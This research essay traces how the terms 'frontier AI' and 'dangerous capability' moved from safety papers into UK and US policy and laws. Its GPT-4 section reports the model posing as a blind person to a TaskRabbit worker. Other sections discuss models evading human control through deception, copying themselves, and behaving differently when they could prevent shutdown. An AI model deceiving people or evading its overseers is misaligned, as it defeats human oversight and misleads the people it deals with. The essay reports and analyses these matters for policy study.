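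Gaps in citation data matter particularly for AI. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, checked 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019 against Overton's records and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them. The share was 12.34% in the social sciences and humanities but 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. The low figure doesn't prove that the database misses citations, because governments may have little use for most computer science papers. But the matching relied on DOIs, and many reports that institutes publish on their own websites have none.

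Citations also take time to accumulate. Fang and colleagues found that policy documents had cited 6.47% of the papers from 2010 by June 2020, compared with 0.78% of those from 2019. A 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities may look unimportant in such data only because it is new.

Overton's growth also makes trends hard to interpret. In June 2020, about 14.5% of its documents had a detected scientific reference, nearly twice the share that Murat and colleagues reported five years later. Overton had added almost 15 million documents in between, and Murat and colleagues counted only references they could confirm in an academic database, so the lower share doesn't mean governments had lost interest in science. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024) used only Overton's documents from the US federal government and American think tanks, and found that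 the share citing science rose from 5% in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2020.

### Who puts research in front of regulators

A US federal agency planning a rule generally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them. These comments therefore show what evidence advocates offer officials. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from their 40 dockets and kept 2,664. They dropped form letters, supplementary attachments and comments shorter than two pages. Most of the short comments came from individuals, so the results mainly describe organisations.

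They found the citations with Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, using separate instructions for comments with links, footnotes and reference lists. They tested it on 101 comments whose citations people had already marked by hand. Roughly four in five of the passages the model extracted matched a human annotation, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations people had marked. That is accurate enough for comparing groups of commenters, but not for relying on a particular citation without checking the document.

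The model had instructions to skip any document, such as the EU's data protection law, that a comment named without a link, note or reference. That is reasonable in a study of citations, but a researcher tracing a concept would want those mentions too, since a commenter can pass on an idea by naming a document without citing it.

Among organisations, businesses cited the fewest sources. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The difference was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, so a search limited to journals would miss much of the research cited to regulators about AI.

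Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. If an institute's papers appear repeatedly in a docket, the first thing to check is whether the institute cited them itself.

Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of options that policymakers consider. They base this on the variety of sources the groups cite. The label seems too generous, because a campaigner can cite laws, studies and news articles that all support the same proposal. They acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment endorses. They also did not measure whether regulators acted on any of the evidence, partly because many of the dockets have not yet led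 to a regulation.

### What a citation by an official shows

An agency's own citation of a comment does not by itself show that the comment influenced the rule, because agencies have a legal reason to cite comments they reject. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, explains that courts long treated an agency's response to comments as relevant to whether its rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court also described considering comments as a procedural duty. An agency that ignores an important objection may therefore lose in court, and answering the objection protects the rule even if the agency changes nothing.

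Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) suggests that agencies often cite comments without acting on them. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this because acknowledging comments helps them build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

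Other studies of rulemaking fit this account. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies writing rules with large economic effects made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer language succeeded more often than requests for a different policy. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to comments about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, found that mass comment campaigns at the Environmental Protection Agency affected how the agency handled comments but not the substance of its rules.

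A comment can matter without changing the text, because support for a draft may help the agency resist pressure to weaken it. An organisation may also have persuaded officials before they published the draft. But Love's finding does mean that a citation alone is weak evidence of influence on a rule. US agencies also have no standard way of citing research and comments, so it is often hard to tell how they used either (Goda and Hahn, 2024).

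In Congress, the party in charge affects which papers get cited. Furnas and colleagues studied 49,345 committee reports and hearings and found that only 5.5% of the scientific papers cited in them were cited under both Democratic and Republican control. Among papers cited by left- and right-leaning think tanks, 5.2% were cited by both sides.

These percentages need a baseline, because a paper that only one document cites cannot have citations from both sides. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, therefore looked only at papers with at least two policy citations. They shuffled the party labels at random to estimate how much overlap there would be if party made no difference. For committees and think tanks combined, they expected 14.08% of these papers to have citations from both sides and found 6.70%. For congressional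 citations alone, the gap was narrower, with 20.82% expected and 14.88% found. Partisan selection is real, but the 5.5% figure overstates it.

The number of citations also depends on which party controls a committee. Committees that passed from Republican to Democratic control cited science an average of 188 more times in the following two-year term. A sudden rise in citations to AI safety papers might likewise follow a change of chair and have little to do with the papers. Citing a paper also doesn't mean agreeing with it. Furnas notes in Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics united in science* that one side may cite a paper favourably and the other unfavourably.

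### Tracing how an issue is defined: smoking bans

Governments can also take up a frame without using the same phrases or citing a source. In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest (2018) developed a method for studying this on a large scale. They asked whether the debate about smoking bans in one US state changed as other states adopted bans.

Their data were 52,675 paragraphs about smoking restrictions from 49 newspapers, covering 49 states between 1996 and 2013. They used a *structural topic model*, which finds topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together, and estimates how much of each paragraph belongs to each topic. A paragraph might be 60% about restaurants and 40% about health. The model can also estimate how these shares vary with facts such as when and where the paragraph appeared. The researchers compared 47 models and chose one with 12 topics. The model does not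 name the topics, so they read the most typical words and paragraphs for each one and named it themselves.

They then used an existing estimate of which other states each state tends to follow, based on the spread of 187 policies over 49 years. If a state usually follows ten others and four of them have bans, its share of prior adoptions is roughly 0.4. The model related this share to how common each topic was, controlling for the general trend over time, the newspaper's political leaning, the state's share of smokers and several other factors. The control for time is essential because any two things that grow over the same years will appear to be related.

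A state's newspapers wrote relatively less about bars and restaurants, and more about casinos and enforcement, as more of the states it followed adopted bans. Gilardi and colleagues interpret this as learning. Opponents had predicted that bans would ruin bars and restaurants, and the worry faded when this didn't happen. Studies did often find harm to casinos. The researchers had also expected arguments about health and personal freedom to fade as people came to take them for granted, but these stayed about as common as before.

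The evidence for learning is weaker than it may seem, because the authors did not predict which topics would rise and which would fall. Any change would have supported their interpretation, and only a lack of change would have counted against it. The changes match what happened to restaurants and casinos, which makes the interpretation plausible, but the authors worked it out after seeing the topics. They did predict a direction in the case of health and freedom, and that prediction failed.

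The study also measures how policies affect frames, whereas the question about AI is usually how a frame passed from researchers to governments. It relied on many governments making similar decisions over many years. Only a handful of US states have laws on frontier AI, so a comparable study would have too few adoptions. A topic model could still show when official documents began to discuss biological weapons or loss of control, even in documents that never use the word "frontier". It could not identify where those ideas came from, and it might group opposing arguments under one topic because they share a vocabulary.

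### Ranking the evidence

A shared number can be stronger evidence of copying than shared words, because a drafter has so many numbers to choose from. When two manuscripts contain the same odd error, editors of ancient texts infer that one scribe probably copied the other, or that both copied a lost original. Similarly, a threshold of 37 million users in two laws would suggest that one copied the other or that both drew on a common source. A shared round number is much weaker evidence. If two drafters each pick at random from five plausible powers of ten, they will agree one time in five, so a FLOP figure that appears in two laws may be a coincidence.

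The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how strongly each suggests that content from an earlier source went into an official text. A citation would rank first if the question were only which source officials knew about.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared unusual number | The two texts very probably have a common origin | Who copied whom, and why officials wanted that number |
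| 2 | Shared definition | The official text has the same content as the earlier one; close wording makes copying likely | Whether both drew on a third text or, if the wording differs, reached the same content independently |
| 3 | Citation | The official text's author knew of the source, or had to respond to it | Whether the author read it, agreed with it or changed anything because of it |
| 4 | Shared word | The term was in use by that date | What the author meant by it and where it came from |

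## The term frontier model, from research paper to government

People spoke of "frontier" technology long before anyone used the word for a class of AI models. Nerlich found the adjective in the Oxford English Dictionary, where it means pioneering or cutting-edge. The dictionary's 1955 example concerns guided missiles, and a 2018 example lists AI among "frontier technologies" that could help with health and development.

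Nerlich then searched Nexis, a database of news articles. Many results were irrelevant, such as articles calling AI the next or final frontier, but the phrase "frontier AI" itself began to appear around 2018. A month after the China Daily report, CIO Magazine wrote that China was leading on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". In Scopus, a database of academic articles, she found nine articles containing "frontier AI" and three containing "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest in each group dated from 2019 and had Chinese authors, one on healthcare and the other on finance. The finance article even counted expert systems, a technique from the 1970s, as frontier technology. None of the early uses she quotes refers to a class of dangerous models.

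This search would have missed most of what AI companies wrote, because they publish largely on their own websites. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, gave the need for safety research on "frontier" AI systems as a major reason for the company's existence. Anthropic meant large, highly capable models, though it didn't define the term. At least one company was therefore using the word in roughly its present sense four months before the white paper on frontier AI regulation.

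### What the white paper proposed

Anderljung and colleagues presented the word as their own choice, writing of "what we term 'frontier AI' models". The paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies. They needed a name for foundation models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, whether or not anyone had shown that they were. The possibility of danger matters because some precautions they wanted, such as assessing a model's risks before training it, have to happen before anyone knows what the model can do.

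Read strictly, the definition may not have covered any model then in use. The paper said that existing models did not yet appear to have capabilities this dangerous, but it advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. It also excluded narrow systems, such as one built to design toxic molecules, because their danger is foreseeable and a more specific law can deal with it. A foundation model adapted for the same purpose would count.

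They gave three reasons for regulating these models separately:

- Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so they may release it without noticing a dangerous capability.
- Even developers who know about the danger may fail to prevent misuse. Users find ways around a model's refusals, and a harmful request can look just like a harmless one.
- Training a model takes far more resources than running it. Anyone who steals or downloads a finished model gets capabilities they could not have built themselves.

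The authors wanted governments to help set safety standards, make developers report on their work and give some authority the power to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Under the standards, developers would test for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine their models and reassess the risks if they learned something new after release. In the accompanying blog post, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager estimated that the computing needed to train a frontier model would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rules would affect only a handful of companies. They weren't sure that licensing was warranted yet, and they listed regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, among the open questions.

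The white paper acknowledged that its definition was "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes", since nobody could say exactly where "sufficiently dangerous" began. As a first approximation, it suggested looking at the most advanced foundation models, or at models trained with a very large amount of computing power. Legislators who later defined frontier models by compute were therefore following one of the paper's suggestions, although they left danger out of their definitions.

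### The companies' definition

On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), it would support safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and encourage the use of AI on major social problems. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members...*, treated the forum as a way for the companies to influence regulation. The analyst firm Futurum Group wrote in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* that "frontier models" was "not necessarily a widely-accepted term yet".

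The Forum defined frontier models by capability alone. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they had to exceed the most advanced existing models and be able to "perform a wide variety of tasks". The definition also served as a membership rule, because only organisations that developed and deployed such models could join. A group of leading developers had good reason to define the frontier by who was ahead rather than by danger, since a definition based on danger would have required each company to declare its own products potentially dangerous to join.

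### Two British definitions

By August 2023, British officials could choose between a definition based on danger and one based on capability. In September they used wording close to the first, and then they published wording close to the second. The table compares the descriptions of the danger in each text from the renaming of the taskforce and in each likely source.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
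| White paper, abstract (Anderljung and colleagues) | "pose severe risks to public safety" |
| White paper, introduction | "pose severe risks to public safety and global security" |
| GovAI's post (Anderljung) | "severely threaten public safety and global security" |
| Definition quoted in the press (UKTN) | "severely threaten public safety and global security" |
| Ministerial statement (UK Parliament) | "pose significant risks to public safety and global security" |

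The definition quoted in the press follows GovAI's post, not the white paper. The government's published wording is closer to the white paper's introduction. The two share seven consecutive words, "risks to public safety and global security", preceded by "severe" in the white paper and "significant" in the government's version. This strengthens the case that officials borrowed from GovAI's work, because the government's wording shares only five words with the post.

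It also seems more likely that officials gave journalists the full definition. Nerlich quotes it with the words "term describes" in front, which do not appear in UKTN's article, so she must have taken it from somewhere else. Her source and UKTN could both have taken the definition from a government briefing, though one journalist could also have copied another.

The taskforce's concern with safety, however, was older than its new name. In June, the UK government had already promised in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research". GovAI's researchers knew about the taskforce, since their post asked how their proposals would fit into it. On the day of the renaming, the Frontier AI Taskforce also announced that Divya Siddarth, a co-author of the white paper, would join on secondment. She could have brought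 the paper's ideas into government, but her appointment can't explain a name announced the same day unless she was already advising the department.

For the summit, the UK government adopted the capability definition. Apart from the change to "match or exceed", it kept the Forum's conditions almost word for word, including the "wide variety of tasks". The government said it had built on definitions from "civil society and corporate actors" but did not name any of them.

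The summit's scope then brought back danger as a criterion, but only for narrow models. A diagram in the government's discussion paper shows that the summit would cover frontier AI and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. A general-purpose model needed only to be advanced to qualify. Anderljung and colleagues had excluded narrow models altogether, so the summit's scope differed from theirs for both kinds of model.

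The taskforce kept its new name for only eight weeks. On 2 November it became the AI Safety Institute, with the same chair and advisory board, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It continued to test advanced models, but its name no longer included "frontier".

### The dispute over who coined the term

About two weeks before the summit, Jack Stilgoe wrote that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, asked for his source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the white paper, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", though he understood that people had used the term earlier. This exchange prompted Nerlich to start her search.

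The author list supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. Four of the 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth had worked on the paper as a contractor for the company. Two were at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI, the research arm of another developer. The other 15 had no such affiliation.

But the authors did not contribute equally. A note in the white paper credits three people with setting its direction as well as with writing and research: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. GovAI called Anderljung and O'Keefe the paper's lead authors in a webinar announcement, *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* "A few OpenAI coauthors" is accurate as a count but understates what OpenAI's staff did. Being listed as an author did not imply endorsement by the author's employer, so the paper can't be treated as a statement of OpenAI's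 policy.

Stilgoe was probably wrong that OpenAI coined the term, given the uses from 2018 and Anthropic's in March 2023. His complaint about the agenda doesn't depend on that, and the resemblance between the summit's definition and the Forum's supports it better than who used the term first. Company staff also helped with early work on a legal definition. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes workshops the centre held with another think tank in the summer of 2023. The participants included sceptics of frontier regulation, and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI were technical contributors.

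The summit's agenda, however, concentrated on biological and cyber misuse and on loss of control. These risks all appear in the white paper, but none of them appear in the Forum's definition. The government seems to have taken its wording from the companies and its priorities from the safety researchers, or from advisers who shared their concerns. The two influences are hard to separate because some of those researchers worked for the companies.

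In *The Harms of Terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh called for people to reject the term "frontier AI", partly because the metaphor carries a history of colonial expansion. Nerlich had also connected the word "frontier" with American myths about the Wild West, but she thought it was good at attracting attention because it suggests both pioneering work and danger. Helfrich's objection is stronger against speeches and company names than against laws, because a statute applies to whichever models meet its definition, even if the metaphor can make their developers look like pioneers. Legislators can also regulate the same models without using the word.

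### American orders and laws

Biden's executive order of October 2023 regulated "dual-use foundation models" and made danger central to their definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from LawAI, reproduces that definition. A model had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyber operations, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

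Anderljung and colleagues had given the same three examples, along with personalised disinformation. They had written of models evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The wording is so unusual that the two lists very probably have a common origin. The order's drafters seem to have drawn on the white paper, or a source behind it, without using its term.

The order's requirement to report to the government, however, was based on compute rather than danger. It applied to models above a set threshold until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition.

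California's legislature did the reverse, using the term without the danger condition. Its Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) had "frontier" in the title, but its duties applied to "covered models". In the final version, these were models that exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, along with certain models derived from them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked three experts to prepare a report on how the state should govern AI.

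*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defined frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Its writers knew the research behind the older definition. Rishi Bommasani had given feedback on the white paper, and three of the white paper's authors (Anderljung, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield) reviewed a draft of the California report. The report left danger out of its definition but warned that powerful AI could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm without proper safeguards. It took no position on any particular bill.

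In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law uses "frontier model" as its legal category and defines it as a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act uses the same amount. Both laws protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents and to produce transparency reports that include risk assessments.

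SB 53 deals with danger separately. It defines "catastrophic risk" by the deaths or damage that a frontier model could contribute to, and it requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage that risk. But whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on how much compute its developer used, not on how dangerous the model is.

The change in definition also affects which models count as frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues named Alibaba's QwQ-32B as an example in the March 2025 report that informed California's policy. The model almost certainly falls outside California's law, SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters, so by the formula for training compute, Alibaba would have needed about 520 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, many times more than developers were using at the time.

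Bommasani and colleagues described bills in Illinois and New York that would require frontier AI companies to publish protocols for the most severe risks and undergo annual third-party audits. But Sexton's list of the governments that regulated frontier models in May 2026 included only the EU, California and New York.

### A definition without a threshold

In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defined frontier AI by its capabilities, "without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute". Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had questioned Stilgoe's claim three years earlier, led the work with Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

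The report came from a committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an event started by China's internet regulator. Contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as researchers from outside China. Despite these connections, the report is not Chinese government policy. It states that its conclusions do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

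The report's definition is much broader than the one from 2023. It covers models at the frontier of a specialised field, which Anderljung and colleagues had left out, and also agents and robots built on frontier models. The boundary can shift with a system's tools and permissions, so connecting an existing model to new tools might bring it within the definition. The report adds that such systems "may give rise to major risks", but doesn't make this a condition for being frontier AI.

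A flexible definition suits an annual survey of a changing technology, but in a statute it would leave companies unable to tell in advance whether the law applied to them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues for compute thresholds because developers can estimate training compute before they begin.

### Grades of adoption

None of these documents combines the white paper's term and its danger condition with a legal duty. Biden's order came closest in content but used a different term. The two state laws impose duties on developers of "frontier models" but define those models by compute.

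| Document | Is danger part of the definition? | Grade reached |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce announcement, 2023 | Only in the sentence quoted in the press | Term; also definition if officials supplied that sentence |
| UK summit introduction and discussion paper, 2023 | No | Definition, but close to the Forum's instead of the white paper's |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Yes, although compute initially decided who had to report | Rule, without the term |
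| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | No | Term, in the title of a bill that never took effect |
| California report, 2025 | No | Term, in advice commissioned by the governor |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | No; separate provisions address severe risks | Rule |
| World Internet Conference report, 2026 | No; mentioned as a possible consequence | None, because it does not state any government's position |

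## Dangerous capability, from model evaluations to legal definitions

Biden's order defined dual-use foundation models partly by the harmful tasks they might perform well. Five months earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had set out a longer list of such abilities. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, GovAI, universities and other research groups. Seven of them, including Anderljung, Leung and Siddarth, also worked on the white paper on frontier AI regulation. They named nine dangerous capabilities:

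- *Cyber offence*: finding weaknesses in computer systems, writing code to exploit them and avoiding detection.
- *Deception*: telling believable lies, keeping track of what to withhold and impersonating a human.
- *Persuasion and manipulation*: changing people's beliefs or getting them to do things they otherwise would not.
- *Political strategy*: the planning that someone needs to gain and use political influence.
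- *Weapons acquisition*: getting access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
- *Long-horizon planning*: making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them when something goes wrong.
- *AI development*: building new AI systems, or making the people who build them much more productive.
- *Situational awareness*: knowing that it is a model, and whether it is in training, under test or in use.
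- *Self-proliferation*: escaping its local environment, earning money and running copies of itself elsewhere.

The list leaves out skills that help with almost anything, such as understanding text. The authors expected the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities, though a model that lacks one of them might get it from its user or from a person it hires.

The paper distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, and treats the second as a question of *alignment*. A model may be able to lie convincingly but never do so unless a user asks. If a criminal uses the model, its capabilities may be enough to cause harm. Without misuse, harm of this kind also requires a tendency to use those capabilities badly. The paper's rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment.

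They expected tendencies to be harder to test than capabilities. A model may state that it doesn't object to being shut down, yet act differently when it has a real chance to prevent a shutdown. This may help explain why governments took up capabilities first.

### The tests on GPT-4

Researchers were already running such tests. In February 2023 Leung and two others organised a one-day workshop on "dangerous capabilities evaluations". In March OpenAI published its *GPT-4 System Card*, an account of the model's risks based partly on tests by more than 50 outside experts.

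The experts asked GPT-4 a set of questions about weapons and searched for the answers with ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours without losing accuracy, and they thought it would be most useful to people without scientific training. But many of its answers were vague or wrong, and an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment. In the cyber tests, GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities but was poor at writing code to exploit them.

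The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help. OpenAI reported that it probably could not. However, ARC had tested earlier versions of the model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own additional training on it.

In one well-known episode, GPT-4 needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned in text hidden from the worker that it should not reveal that it was, and it posed as a blind person. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring someone. The episode is fair evidence that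 GPT-4 could deceive a stranger in a short exchange, but not that it could devise and carry out such a plan alone.

OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Some of the same people were also writing the policy proposals. Leung worked at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano of ARC co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The tests and the list therefore aren't independent sources for the same concerns.

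### The American definition, item by item

The table shows the three dangerous tasks named in Biden's order (White House, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) alongside the list and the GPT-4 tests.

| Example in the order | Closest entry in the list of nine | Closest test of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Weapons acquisition, which includes giving usable instructions for a biological weapon | Questions about all four kinds of weapon |
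| Enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically | Cyber offence, which includes both steps | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities |
| Permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation | No single entry; deception, situational awareness and self-proliferation each cover part of it | ARC's test of self-copying, including the lie to the worker |

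All three examples describe capabilities, and the definition does not require a model to have any tendency to cause harm. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse. It also meets the definition if someone could easily modify it to perform the dangerous task. This is close to the researchers' rule of assuming the worst about how a model will be used.

The first two examples are weak evidence that the drafters borrowed from AI safety research. Governments worried about terrorists with biological weapons and about cyberattacks long before anyone trained a large language model. A security official asked to list the dangers of a powerful new technology would probably have named both.

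The third example differs from the others because the idea that software might deceive the people supervising it comes mainly from AI safety research. Security officials worry about deception too, but by spies and foreign governments. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that the drafters drew on AI safety research (the numbers here are invented). She thinks they would have included cyber attacks with 95% probability if they had and 90% if they hadn't, so finding cyber attacks in the order multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90 and raises the probability of borrowing from 50% to 51%. For evasion by deception, she puts the chances at 50% and 5%, so finding it multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

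This calculation doesn't show which text the drafters used. The list of nine has no entry that combines deception with escape from oversight, and officials may have read about the TaskRabbit worker in a newspaper. The distinctive item suggests a link to a community of researchers, but the only evidence for a particular text is the wording the item shares with the white paper.

In a commentary published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative", although he thought the best models had shown early signs of the abilities. The definition still spread within government. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, repeated it in a 2024 report on models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download.

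### The British papers of October 2023

A few days before Biden signed the order, the UK government published a three-part report for its summit. According to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, one part drew on sources including intelligence assessments. British officials therefore had their own source on security threats, so a mention of biological or cyber attacks in the report need not have come from AI safety research.

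The discussion paper that formed another part has a more telling passage on loss of control, quoted in the LessWrong post *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*. The drafters write that AI agents might come to exceed human experts in areas such as "political strategy, weapons design, or self-improvement". Political strategy is one of the nine dangerous capabilities, and the researchers had also used the phrase "weapons design". The two are an odd pair, so the drafters probably knew the list or had help from someone who did. They also called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", so they took up the idea without committing themselves to it.

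Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, who both helped write the list, were among the eight experts acknowledged for reviewing the UK government's discussion paper. Either could have suggested the phrase, but the reviewers only commented on the text, and they also included Arvind Narayanan and Sara Hooker, who had not worked on the list.

The discussion paper's citations are less helpful. Like the list, the paper cites work by Wei and colleagues from 2022 and by Bubeck and colleagues from 2023, but both were so widely read in the field that anyone writing about recent progress might have cited them.

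The term also entered British documents that month. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote that frontier systems "can exhibit dangerous capabilities". A few days later, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) recorded the concern that an open model "with dangerous capabilities" cannot be withdrawn after its release. Neither document imposes a duty on companies.

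The AI Safety Institute then planned tests for dangerous capabilities. Its approach to evaluations, published in February 2024, included sets of test questions, expert attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of models acting as agents, and studies of *uplift*. An uplift study measures how much a model helps someone with a harmful task compared with existing tools such as web search. OpenAI's experts had done an informal version of this with GPT-4. The institute was not a regulator, so a bad result could not by itself stop a release.

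### Capability as a trigger

A test affects what a developer does only if someone has decided how to respond to the result. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* advised developers to delay or pause training after sufficiently worrying results. It also suggested that developers tell each other when a model passed "certain dangerous capability thresholds".

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. It worked on the policy with METR, which grew out of ARC's evaluations team. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the structure as an "if-then commitment", meaning that if a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out that the model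 had reached the relevant threshold, though it had not shown that it had.

Governments took up the structure at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to identify thresholds of their own.

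The commitments did not require capability thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that signatories could also use estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the context in which people would use the model. The choice of capability as the trigger came mainly from the companies. Leading companies were already making this kind of promise when governments endorsed it, so it is difficult to credit the Seoul text with changing the companies' behaviour.

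According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, failed to publish the safety framework they had promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Jacobs's reasoning about sacrifice applies here, because stopping work on a model can require a much larger sacrifice than publishing a policy, and Anthropic removed the promise to stop. The change shows that a voluntary threshold binds a company only as long as the company wants it to. It doesn't show that Anthropic disbelieved in the danger, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if others continue.

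### Catastrophic harm in American law

California's SB 53 starts from harm. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
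- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The subjects of Biden's three examples all reappear, but as things a model does while causing harm. The legislators also added ordinary crimes, which have no separate entry in the researchers' list.

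SB 53 covers far smaller harms than the 2023 paper, which illustrated "extreme" risk with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Those figures are hundreds of times higher than the ones in SB 53. An attack that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under Californian law but would be far smaller than the harms the paper was about.

California's SB 53 defines which harms count as catastrophic but leaves the capability thresholds to large developers. They must publish how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do when it passes a threshold.

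The law also covers a model's conduct. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Because the ability to deceive is not enough to require a report, the law brings back part of the distinction between capability and tendency, which the drafters of Biden's definition had left out.

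According to Zhang and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical text. The two laws are therefore poor evidence that researchers persuaded each state separately.

The federal government has returned to defining models by capability, but of the three examples it kept only cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, told agencies to develop a classified process for deciding whether a system's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers may volunteer such models for government review before release. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety under Biden to security under Trump.

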